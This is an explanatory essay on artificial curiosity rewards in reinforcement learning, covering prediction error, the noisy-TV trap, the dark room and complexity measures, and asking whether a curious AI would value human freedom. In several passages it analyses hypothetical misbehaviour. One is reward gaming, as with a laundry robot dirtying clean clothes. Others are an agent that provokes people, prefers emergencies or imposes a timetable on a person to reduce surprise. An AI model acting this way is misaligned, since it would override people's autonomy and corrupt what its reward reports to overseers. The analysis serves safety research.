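# Curiosity as a motive for AI agents, and whether a curious AI would want people to be free

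## Curious agents and the question of human freedom

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for meeting something new, surprising or informative, apart from any outside task. Researchers have worked on these methods since the early 1990s, mostly to get learning programs to explore. More recently, the idea has appeared in arguments about AI safety. Elon Musk has claimed that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity because people are interesting. The Interesting World hypothesis applies similar reasoning to human autonomy, the ability to choose among real options and act on the choice without coercion.

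Both arguments raise the question of whether an AI rewarded for finding things interesting would want people around, and whether it would want them free. It could want people around without wanting them free, just as an entomologist may find ants fascinating and keep them in a glass tank. Much depends on the formula used to define "interesting", and researchers have proposed several that disagree.

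### Agents and their rewards

The formulas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes an environment and chooses actions according to a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. After each action, a reward function returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) treats the reward function as the definition of the agent's task. This follows the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who hold that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its policy steers towards it.

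Extrinsic reward pays for achieving something outside the agent, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, predictions or learning. Engineers usually add the two together:

r = r_ext + β × r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β (beta) is a number the engineer picks to set how much the intrinsic reward counts.

The second term is there because outside reward is often rare. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that both people and simulated agents can play. The player sees an image with three buttons under it, and each button leads to another image. Only the three goal images, out of 61, give a reward. Six correct clicks lead from the first image to a goal. At each step, one button moves the player forward, one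 drops the player into a trap that leads back to the start, and the third makes no progress. A player who clicks at random therefore reaches a goal without hitting a trap about once in 64 attempts. If the path were 20 steps long, the chance would be about one in a million. Until the agent first reaches a goal, it has no outside reward to learn from, but a reward for reaching unfamiliar images lets it learn in the meantime.

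Lintunen notes that most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns, so the same event brings a different reward later. For example, a game gives the same reward for the hundredth coin as for the first, but a reward for surprise shrinks as the agent comes to expect the coin. An agent driven by such rewards has no fixed set of interests, so people would hold its interest only as long as they kept giving it intrinsic reward.

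### Uncertainty in bits

Several definitions of curiosity measure uncertainty, and the usual unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, which a single yes-or-no question settles. For a source whose outcomes have probabilities p, the general measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all the outcomes. A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5. Each contributes half a bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits.

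The probabilities used to calculate entropy depend on the observer. Once a fair coin has landed, someone who has seen the result has no uncertainty left, while someone who hasn't still has one bit. Entropy also doesn't measure whether anyone learns anything from the outcome. A thousand tosses of a fair coin carry 1,000 bits, yet the next toss is as uncertain as the first.

### Curiosity as an end and as a means

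An agent may have terminal curiosity, meaning that information itself earns reward and the agent seeks it for its own sake, or it may gather information instrumentally, to help it get something else.

Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe a common view among psychologists that only the terminal kind, seeking information for its own sake, counts as curiosity. On this view, a gambler who pays a small amount to learn the outcome before placing a bet is not acting out of curiosity. Kidd and Hayden also explain why observers have trouble telling the two kinds apart. A rhesus monkey will work at a colour task just to look at its surroundings. It may want only the look, it may assume that the view will show something useful, or evolution may have favoured monkeys that collect information in nearly every situation. Kidd and Hayden therefore use a broader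 definition of curiosity as a drive for information, whatever the reason for it.

Some researchers value understanding mainly as a means to action. Lange and Kording (2025) write in *Causality in the human niche* that "*doing* is always the ultimate goal of *modeling*," though they too list an intrinsic value of understanding among people's goals. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein offer a way to hold both views. Nobody can foresee how useful a piece of knowledge will be, so a mind that inquired only when it could see the benefit would inquire too little. A drive to make sense of things corrects for this, and they compare it to a subsidy on activities that produce knowledge.

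The r_int term is such a subsidy. Engineers normally add it to improve scores, but the agent receives it whether or not the score improves. An agent that studies people only to succeed at something else loses its reason to keep them around once success no longer depends on them. If r_int is a terminal reward, the agent has a reason to keep people around as long as they generate r_int, though a large enough reward through r_ext can outweigh that reason.

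### What draws human curiosity

Psychologists were studying what makes things interesting well before programmers gave agents an intrinsic reward (r_int). Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 article, argued that animals often seek an optimal amount of novelty, surprise or complexity, and that both too little and too much put them off. Adults in his experiments looked longer at complex figures than at simple ones, but their looking time fell when the figures were extremely complex. The optimal level also depends on the observer. Berlyne cites studies in which newborns looked longest at a chequerboard of 2 by 2 squares, eight-week-olds preferred a moderately complex board, and 20-week-olds preferred one of 24 by 24.

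In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. It is rather like hunger, in that a little information increases it and enough information ends it. Kidd and Hayden cite a trivia experiment that fits this account. People were most curious about an answer when they had some idea of it but lacked confidence, and they would pay to see it immediately even though they could find out for free after the session.

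*The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the gap theory in which curiosity is proportional to w × H, where H is the entropy of a person's beliefs about the answer and w is how much attention the question gets. Someone torn evenly between Venus and Mercury as the hottest planet has one bit of uncertainty and probably wants to settle it. Someone who knows nothing about planets has more uncertainty but pays the question hardly any attention, so the product is low. It falls to zero once the person knows the answer, however important the subject.

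Another possible reason people prefer the middle is that they are drawn to whatever they are getting better at, which is seldom very easy or impossible. If so, they are attracted by a fall in uncertainty rather than by uncertainty itself. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested this on 382 people with a guessing game about what four families of cartoon monsters liked to eat. Three families followed rules that ranged from easy to hard. The fourth ate at random, so there was nothing to learn. Players had 250 turns to divide among the families as they pleased. For more than 70 per cent of the players in the analysis, the model that best predicted their choices used both their recent success rate and the recent change in that rate.

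Following the change in their success rate seems to have kept people away from the random family, which could not be learned. Players who mostly followed difficulty drifted towards that family after about 80 turns, and 35 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 per cent of those who mostly followed progress. But about half of the players were told to learn as much as they could, and that group spent 37 per cent of its turns on the random family, more than on any other. People who are trying to learn can still spend their time on noise if they mistake it for a hard problem.

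In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) got a cleaner result from 55 students, who guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The students tended to stay with a character while their guesses were improving and to leave when progress slowed. They liked the noisiest character least. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that 102 four-year-olds also favoured activities that were newer and offered more learning progress.

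The image game of Modirshanechi and colleagues suggests the opposite. At the fourth image on the path, the button that made no progress led to a region of 50 images that followed one another at random. Players who had found the goal worth two francs, and knew that goals worth three and four existed, kept exploring that region round after round. Some returned to it even after finding the four-franc goal, when doing so could not earn them more money. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared several models of these choices. The best fit was a model in which players seek novelty, measured by how rarely they had seen an image before. Models in which players seek information gain or surprise fit less well.

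Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of noise. The unlearnable monsters and the erratic character offered more of the same, whereas the random region kept showing players pictures they had rarely seen. Modirshanechi and colleagues liken this to switching between television channels or scrolling through social media. People do often explore where their uncertainty is falling, but novelty can draw them to a place where they learn little. An engineer who wanted to make an AI "curious as people are" would still have to choose between quite different formulas.

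### Four sources to compare

A few imaginary sources make the differences between formulas easy to calculate. Each shows the agent one of four symbols a day: A, B, C or D. The agent knows from the start what type of source it is watching, but may not know the details.

The **clock** cycles through the symbols A, B, C and D in order, then repeats. After seeing one symbol, the agent can predict every later day with certainty.

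Each symbol in the **static** has probability 0.25 every day, whatever came before, so the agent always faces 2 bits of uncertainty a day.

For the **resident under a compulsory timetable**, the symbol stands for the day's activity, which is gardening, reading, cooking or walking. An authority has fixed one activity for each day of the week, and the week repeats. The agent does not know the timetable. With four equally likely activities for each day, there are 16,384 possible timetables, so the agent has 2 bits to learn per day, or 14 in total. After one full week it has learned all 14 and can predict everything the resident will do.

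The **free resident** chooses among the same four activities. Each day the resident picks a current favourite with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The favourite contributes 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), about 0.36 bits, and the others about 0.33 bits each, which totals about 1.36 bits a day for an agent that knows the favourite. Every 30 days the favourite changes to one of the other three activities, each equally likely. The agent knows the change is coming but has to learn the new favourite from the resident's behaviour.

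| Source | Daily uncertainty once the agent knows the pattern | What there is to learn | Activities open to the person each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 bits | At most 2 bits, on the first day | No person |
| Static | 2 bits | Nothing | No person |
| Resident under a timetable | 0 bits | 14 bits, in the first week | 1 |
| Free resident | About 1.36 bits | 2 bits for the first favourite, then about 1.58 bits every 30 days | 4 |

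The free resident is a crude stand-in for a human being. Real people have reasons, talk about them, and invent activities that no one listed in advance. But the stand-in is enough to separate three things that are easy to confuse in arguments about curious AI: how unpredictable people are, how much an observer can learn from them, and how many options they have.

Over 30 days the free resident produces about 41 bits of day-to-day unpredictability, but hardly any of it helps the agent predict the next month. The lasting discovery is the resident's new favourite activity, which is worth about 1.58 bits. The resident under the timetable has no choice, but supplies 14 bits in a single week. Unpredictability also doesn't show how many options a person has. An authority could make a resident roll a four-sided die each morning and obey it, and that resident would be as unpredictable as static. A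 neighbour who is free to choose any of the four activities might garden every day for forty years because they love it, and have an entropy of zero.

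## Rewarding surprise: agents that get stuck on a noisy television

The oldest method for making an artificial agent curious rewards it for wrong predictions. Before each step, the agent's model of its environment predicts what the agent will observe next. The agent's intrinsic reward is the prediction error, which is the difference between that prediction and the actual observation. Training also corrects the model, so familiar places produce less and less reward and the agent has to go somewhere new. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991, according to Bhaskara and Wang's *Curiosity-Critic* (2026).

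If the model gives its predictions as probabilities, the error comes out in bits:

r_int = −log₂ p(what the agent observed)

An event the model gave a probability of 0.25 earns 2 bits, and an event it was certain of earns nothing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this formula but point out that it keeps rewarding the agent where the environment is truly random, because even a perfect model makes errors there. The average reward then equals the entropy of whatever comes next.

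That is enough to work out what an agent would earn from watching each of the four sources:

| Source | Daily reward once the agent knows the pattern | Total reward in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 bits | 730 bits |
| Free resident | About 1.36 bits | About 515 bits |
| Resident under a timetable | 0 bits | 14 bits |
| Clock | 0 bits | At most 2 bits |

The agent gets more than thirty times as much reward from watching the free resident as from watching the resident under the timetable. On this definition, a curious agent has a reason to prefer free people to regimented ones, though it would rather watch static than any person. It also has no interest in freedom as such. Making the free resident obey a four-sided die would raise its reward by about 0.64 bits a day, and it would get no reward from watching the neighbour who always chooses to garden.

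### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Real agents usually see images rather than four symbols, and images are full of detail that the agent doesn't need to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that had to predict every pixel would never predict their movement correctly, so it would stay curious about the leaves forever.

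Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, makes predictions about a summary of the image. A neural network, φ (phi), turns each screen into a list of 288 numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the agent's action and predicts the next features. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r_int = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(next screen) − φ(next screen)‖²

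Here φ̂ is the forward model's prediction, the double bars with the square mean "square each difference and add them up", and η (eta) sets the scale. Suppose there are only two features, the forward model predicts 2 and 5, and the next screen gives 3 and 7. The squared differences are 1 and 4, so with η at 1 the reward is half their sum, 2.5.

The method depends on which details of the screen φ keeps. Pathak and colleagues trained φ on a separate task, in which a third network takes the features of two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. When the agent turns left, the walls shift across the screen, so the features need to include that shift. The leaves move whatever the agent does, which makes them no help in predicting the action, so training doesn't push φ to record them.

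Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the shooting game *Doom*, where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent found the vest every time, while an agent without curiosity never learned to find it. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs. The researchers then covered 40 per cent of the screen with random noise. Starting 270 steps away, the agent that predicted features still got a perfect score, but an agent that predicted pixels struggled. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward except curiosity, the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, since dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict.

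The filter gives a curious agent more reason to provoke people than to leave them alone and watch. Pathak and colleagues wanted φ to keep whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. But training directly rewards only features that help identify the agent's own action, and Burda and colleagues warn that such features can miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect. An agent behind one-way glass would get little or no reward from a resident's choice between gardening and reading, because that choice reveals nothing about what the agent did. If the agent knocked on the glass and the resident jumped, the reaction could earn a reward because it would help reveal the agent's action.

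### Fifty-four environments without a score

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested what agents would do with no extrinsic reward in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two robot simulations, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because an agent can learn to play well just by avoiding it. Without that signal, dying was bad for an agent only if what followed was boring.

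The agents often learned to play anyway. A curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games when it used features like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and in 70 per cent when its features came from a network left at its random initial settings. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing restores the full wall that the agent has seen many times, so the agent encountered more surprise by staying alive. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels. When curiosity drove both players in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

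The researchers suspected that much of this success came from the design of the games. A good designer keeps showing the player something new as a reward for playing well, so an agent that looks for new things ends up playing well. In games without that connection, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones. The results are therefore little evidence of how prediction error would steer an agent in a world that nobody had designed to reward good play with novelty.

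### The television

To test whether noise attracts curious agents, Burda and colleagues used a maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the reward consistently when given enough time.

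The features were expected to filter out noise, as they had in the *Doom* maze, but this time the agent had a remote control. The features can ignore random pixels that appear whatever the agent does, but they have to record a picture that changes when the agent presses a button, because that change depends on its actions. The agent could then produce its own surprises without going anywhere.

Agents also found randomness that researchers had not added. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a curious agent in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, and the car can drop dynamite that goes off at an unpredictable moment. The agent repeatedly drove in and out, dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks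 sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it explored less and less of the maze. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the agent was exploring well.

### A question with a fixed answer

Another way to avoid noise is to stop predicting what will happen next. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a neural network, the target, whose settings are random and never change. For any screen, the target returns a list of arbitrary numbers, and the same screen always gives the same list. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The reward is the predictor's squared error, which is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones.

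The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts the future, which may be unpredictable, whereas random network distillation predicts a fixed function of the present screen, which always has a predictable answer. Random network distillation in effect measures novelty, much like count-based methods, which give a bonus such as 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) extended count-based methods to large environments by using a statistical model to estimate n from how familiar a state is.

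Random network distillation became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. Agents using the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no curiosity bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen averaged 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary could not reliably predict which room it would be in next.

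Once the distillation agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often kept playing with dangerous things, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and the agent has seen few of them. A novelty reward favors whatever is rare, even if it is rare because it is dangerous rather than precious. So an agent with real power over people might find an emergency more rewarding than an ordinary day.

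The four sources show only four symbols, so none of them would hold such an agent for long. The predictor would soon learn the target's output for each symbol, and the reward would fade for both static and the free resident. Noise becomes attractive again when each observation looks new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* a button that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Agents using random network distillation got trapped, as did those using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features.

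### Subtracting the noise

Most later fixes try to separate errors that more experience would remove from errors that would remain however much the agent learned. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent should receive intrinsic reward only for the first kind, and that this reward should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

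Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next screen and how large the error in that prediction is likely to be. The agent's reward is the actual squared error minus a multiple of the expected one. The network predicts a noisy television's next screen badly, but it soon learns to expect a large error there, and the reward disappears. With this reward, their agents did not get stuck on the button with the random photographs. They acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove exactly the noise, and that the error estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

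Bhaskara and Wang used a setting simple enough to show the trap in numbers. Their agent moves around a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, so the agent can learn it. Each cell in the other half shows a fresh random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the agent's model predicted the learnable half:

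| What the agent was rewarded for | Average error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, looking at the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, looking at the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus learned noise | 1.86 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random cells and learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. The best method trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and rewards only error above that estimate. The critic has an easier task than the model because it learns only how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell shows. Within about 400 steps, it had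 a good estimate for the random cells. Bhaskara and Wang have tried the method only in this grid, which has no walls, so moving at random was already a decent strategy.

Researchers have reduced the problem in larger environments but not solved it. Hou, An and Du (2025) still call it open in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They let agents explore a simulation of a car in a valley, then added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. Coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 91 to 13 per cent for an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features, from 46 to 28 per cent for random network distillation, and from 33 to 13 per cent for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress, fell only from 77 to 67 per cent, though several rivals had explored more without noise. Other researchers reward information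 gain, which also separates the two kinds of error but takes a lot of computing.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, would change the environment as well as the reward. He reviews how intrinsic rewards fail to keep agents exploring, and proposes an experiment with limited resources, in which an agent cannot keep up the same stable behaviour forever. An agent that had to find food would sometimes have to leave the television. But it might well come straight back after eating, so scarcity alone seems unlikely to keep it exploring.

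Subtracting the noise changes the ranking of the four sources. The reward for watching static falls to 2 − 2 = 0 bits. On an ordinary day, the reward for watching the free resident also falls to 1.36 − 1.36 = 0 bits, because the agent already knows the resident's favourite activity and treats the remaining variation as noise. The agent is rewarded again only when the favourite changes, by about 0.54 bits on the first day and less as it learns the new one. So the fix that stops an agent preferring static to people also removes most of its interest in their everyday choices.

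### Surprise about reward

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses prediction error for a different purpose, to let an agent choose its own goals. The error here concerns reward rather than observations: did things go better or worse than the agent expected? For each possible goal, the agent compares how much reward it would really get by pursuing the goal, V, with its current estimate, V̂. The goal's appeal is the difference:

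U = V − V̂

The agent is not drawn to goals it cannot reach, because V is close to zero, or to goals it has mastered, because the estimate is now accurate. Someone who has found the way out of a maze has no reason to keep walking the same route, but a standard agent would keep walking it if it received a reward at the exit each time.

This agent isn't especially drawn to a noisy television, because random rewards are sometimes better than expected and sometimes worse, and once its estimate is right the surprises cancel out. Gershman also argues that the measure is hard to cheat. An agent that declared everything rewarding would soon come to expect the reward, and U would fall to zero. But the formula eventually gives no value to things the agent already knows are good. Gershman therefore suggests a mixture in which known value also counts. Without it, an agent whose goal was to get to know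 someone would lose interest once it succeeded.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, several research groups have added curiosity bonuses to the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers to a problem, a scoring system rates them, and the higher-rated answers become more likely. Over time the answers tend to become alike, and the model stops trying approaches that might have worked.

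*CDE* (2025) bases its bonus on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found the words of its own answer. Training boosts improbable correct answers more than probable ones, and pushes down hardest on wrong answers the model was confident about. A model can always earn more perplexity by writing strange nonsense, which is the equivalent of the noisy television, so *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for the answer itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar bonus to improbable steps of reasoning, with a penalty that stops a few very unlikely words from dominating the bonus.

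*Count Counts* (2025) gives a bonus for novelty, in the tradition of visit counts, but the bonus needed filtering. On mathematics problems where the model could not run programs, for instance, the method excluded any code the model wrote because it was irrelevant noise. The method also scaled the bonus down to protect the main reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has an optional bonus for answers whose internal representation in the model differs from those of other answers to the same question. A second bonus draws on Schmidhuber's later theory of compression. Both of the paper's bonuses have a weight of only 0.1.

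In all of these projects, the scoring system or some other main reward steers the model in a good direction, and the engineers keep the curiosity bonus small enough not to interfere. The bonus rewards surprise that comes from the model's own writing. It may help a model find an unusual proof, but it gives the model no reason to find people interesting.

### The dark room

An agent that tried to minimise surprise would have the opposite problem. The free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Critics reply that the best way to keep surprise low would be to sit in a dark room forever. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says the poor appeal of such a life shows that "the point of perception and action is not just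 to reduce surprise."

Defenders of the theory answer that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an agent's observations are from how improbable they are given what the agent expects. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 to spending a whole day in a dark room. Such a day carries 10 bits of surprise, even though nothing in the room changes. Animals have evolved to expect to be fed, watered and active, so they act to make those expectations come true. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to live in a dark room for long, although a bat might.

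The answer works well for animals, which inherit their expectations. An artificial agent has only the expectations that its designers or its experience give it. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that an agent sitting still in the dark would minimise its prediction error. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) likewise describes how an artificial agent that prefers whatever it can predict with certainty stays in the part of its environment where it expects the least surprise. To avoid this, the paper temporarily changes a parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model, a period it calls the wandering phase.

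*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to any agent that maximises an internal reward. Whichever state gives the most reward becomes that agent's dark room. A laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes, for example, might dirty clean ones so it can keep washing. In this sense, the noisy television is a dark room for an agent rewarded for surprise.

An agent that minimises surprise ranks the four sources in the reverse order of the first table. The clock and the resident under the timetable don't surprise it at all once it has learned them, while the free resident produces 1.36 bits of surprise a day and static produces 2. If the agent could impose a timetable on the free resident, it would avoid those 1.36 bits every day. The defenders' answer suggests a safeguard, which is to give the agent a firm expectation that people live freely, so that a person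 under compulsion would surprise it. But that protection would come from the designers, who wrote the expectation into the model. An expectation learned only from experience would not protect the resident for long, because after a few weeks of the timetable the agent would have learned to expect that instead.

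## Measuring the complexity of an environment: cream mixing into coffee

Prediction error depends on what an agent has already learned, so an agent that seeks it can lose interest in people as it learns to predict them. An engineer might try to avoid this by measuring how complex the environment itself is and rewarding the agent for preserving whatever scores highest. If people scored highest, the agent would have a lasting reason to preserve them.

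The usual test case for such a measure is cream in coffee. At first the cream lies in a layer on top of the coffee, and one sentence can describe the cup. A little later the cup is full of swirls that would take pages to describe. In the end the mixture is uniformly brown, and one sentence is enough again. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the physicist Sean Carroll with asking why complexity should rise and then fall like this when entropy only rises. The same pattern seems to hold for the universe, which began as a nearly uniform hot soup of particles, contains galaxies and brains today, and will be a thin soup of particles in about 10¹⁰⁰ years.

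### Four ways to score a string

A computer can store a picture of the cup as a string of bits, so we need a way to tell which strings are complex. Shannon entropy, the formula behind the 2 bits a day for static and 0 for the clock, is easy to compute from the probabilities. But it describes a source of strings rather than a single string, so one photograph of a cup has no entropy until someone specifies what other photographs it might have been and how likely each was.

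The Kolmogorov complexity of a single string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the whole record.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because it could be used to determine whether any given program will ever stop, which is impossible. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit, which may be too high because the program can miss patterns. Aaronson (*In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*) also accepts the criticism that the score depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for printing some famous number makes that number look simpler.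 Switching languages changes the score by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for long strings.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same fault as surprise as a guide to what is interesting, since it is higher for static than for the free resident. It is also higher for the mixed cup than for the swirl, because listing every particle's position takes the most bits once the cream is mixed in.

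The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov recognized this problem, and his work led to a remedy called sophistication. It splits the description of a string into two parts: a set that contains the string, and the information needed to pick the string out of that set. The string must be typical of the set, meaning that no further pattern distinguishes it from the other members. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that lists such a set. For a million coin tosses, the set is all strings of a million bits, so sophistication is very low. It is also very low for a million zeros, where the set contains only that string.

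It is much harder to give an example with a high score. *Meaningful Information* shows that almost all the information in some strings is meaningful rather than accidental. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why nobody can point to such a string. For any system of mathematical proof, there is a level of sophistication that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds. Sophistication is also uncomputable, and it is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity.

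Sophistication doesn't work for coffee either. As Aaronson points out, the starting layers, the mixing rule and the number of steps t determine the set of all states the cup could be in after t steps. Writing down a t of one million takes only 20 bits. The swirl is a typical member of that set, so its sophistication is barely higher than that of the separate layers.

The fourth measure, logical depth, is roughly the running time, rather than the length, of the shortest program that produces an object. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls an object deep if it contains evidence of a long computation, or of a process that a computer would need a long time to simulate. A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow because they can be printed quickly, the zeros by a short loop and the tosses by a plain print command. The second million digits of pi might be deep, since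 the known short programs for them are slow, but no one has proved it. Bennett's physical example is a fossil, which could plausibly exist only after a long evolution. An old rock may be shallow despite its age, if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett adds that a fast process can hardly ever turn a shallow object into a deep one. An agent that valued depth would therefore have a good reason not to destroy living things, which it could not quickly replace. But it would not need many of them, or need them alive, so a museum with a good library might satisfy it as well as a city would. Copying an object barely changes its depth, and a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history of life.

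Logical depth is uncomputable as well. It is possible, with enormous effort, to prove that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow. Aaronson doubts that depth is the right measure for the coffee cup, because a program that already contains the outlines of the cream's tendrils can fill in the rest quickly. Bennett replies with a simple simulated system whose depth rises as its history accumulates and falls once the evidence of that history has decayed.

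| Measure | Separate layers | Swirl | Mixed cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity | Low | Middling | High |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low |
| Logical depth | Low | Low, on Aaronson's argument | Low |

### The coffee automaton

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) gave up on a universal definition of complexity and blurred the picture of the cup to get a measure that rises and falls. They simulated the cup as a square grid with cream in every cell of the top half and coffee in every cell of the bottom half. In their interacting model, each cell holds one particle, and each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In their non-interacting model, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of them can share a cell.

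The blurring, which physicists call coarse-graining, replaces each cell with the average of the cells in a square around it. If five of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 square hold cream, the average is about 0.56. The program then sorted the averages into three buckets, for mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and compressed the result with gzip. The size of that file was the measure of complexity, and the compressed size of the unblurred picture was the measure of entropy.

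In both models, entropy rose, while complexity rose to a peak and then fell. Peak complexity grew roughly in proportion to the width of the grid representing the cup.

The peak in the non-interacting model came from the buckets. When cream fades gradually into coffee, some row of cells always lies on the border between two buckets. Tiny fluctuations push cells in that row to one side or the other, and the random pattern makes the file bigger. Aaronson and colleagues tried again with seven buckets, and moved a cell by one bucket if that made it match most of its row. The peak flattened out in the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one.

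They also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. Its particles wander independently, so in a large enough square the amount of cream is almost exactly the average for that height in the cup. The blurred picture then follows from the width of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, and its complexity is at most about:

log₂ n + log₂ t + a constant

For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, the first two terms come to about 20 bits.

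The paper has no such proof for the interacting cup. The file size is only an upper limit on complexity, so a better compressor might find a short description of the swirl. The row adjustment also assumes that a simple cup has horizontal layers, and a cup with the cream on the left would need the same adjustment by columns. Carroll, who had poked the coffee in his picture with a spoon, suspected that an undisturbed cup of real coffee would mix evenly and stay simple.

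The number of buckets can determine the peak complexity. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) applied the method to a simulated gas, using 12 buckets and counting runs of equal values. Complexity started at 2, rose to 12 when every bucket appeared in the list, and ended at 1. With six buckets, a gas that changed steadily from one end to the other could have scored at most 6.

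Blurring can also hide structure completely. Aaronson gives the example of a code that replaces every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, so that 00110 becomes 0101101001. Any message in this code has equal numbers of zeros and ones throughout, so its blurred version looks like a fully mixed cup. Similarly, a page of a novel and a page of random letters both look grey from across a room.

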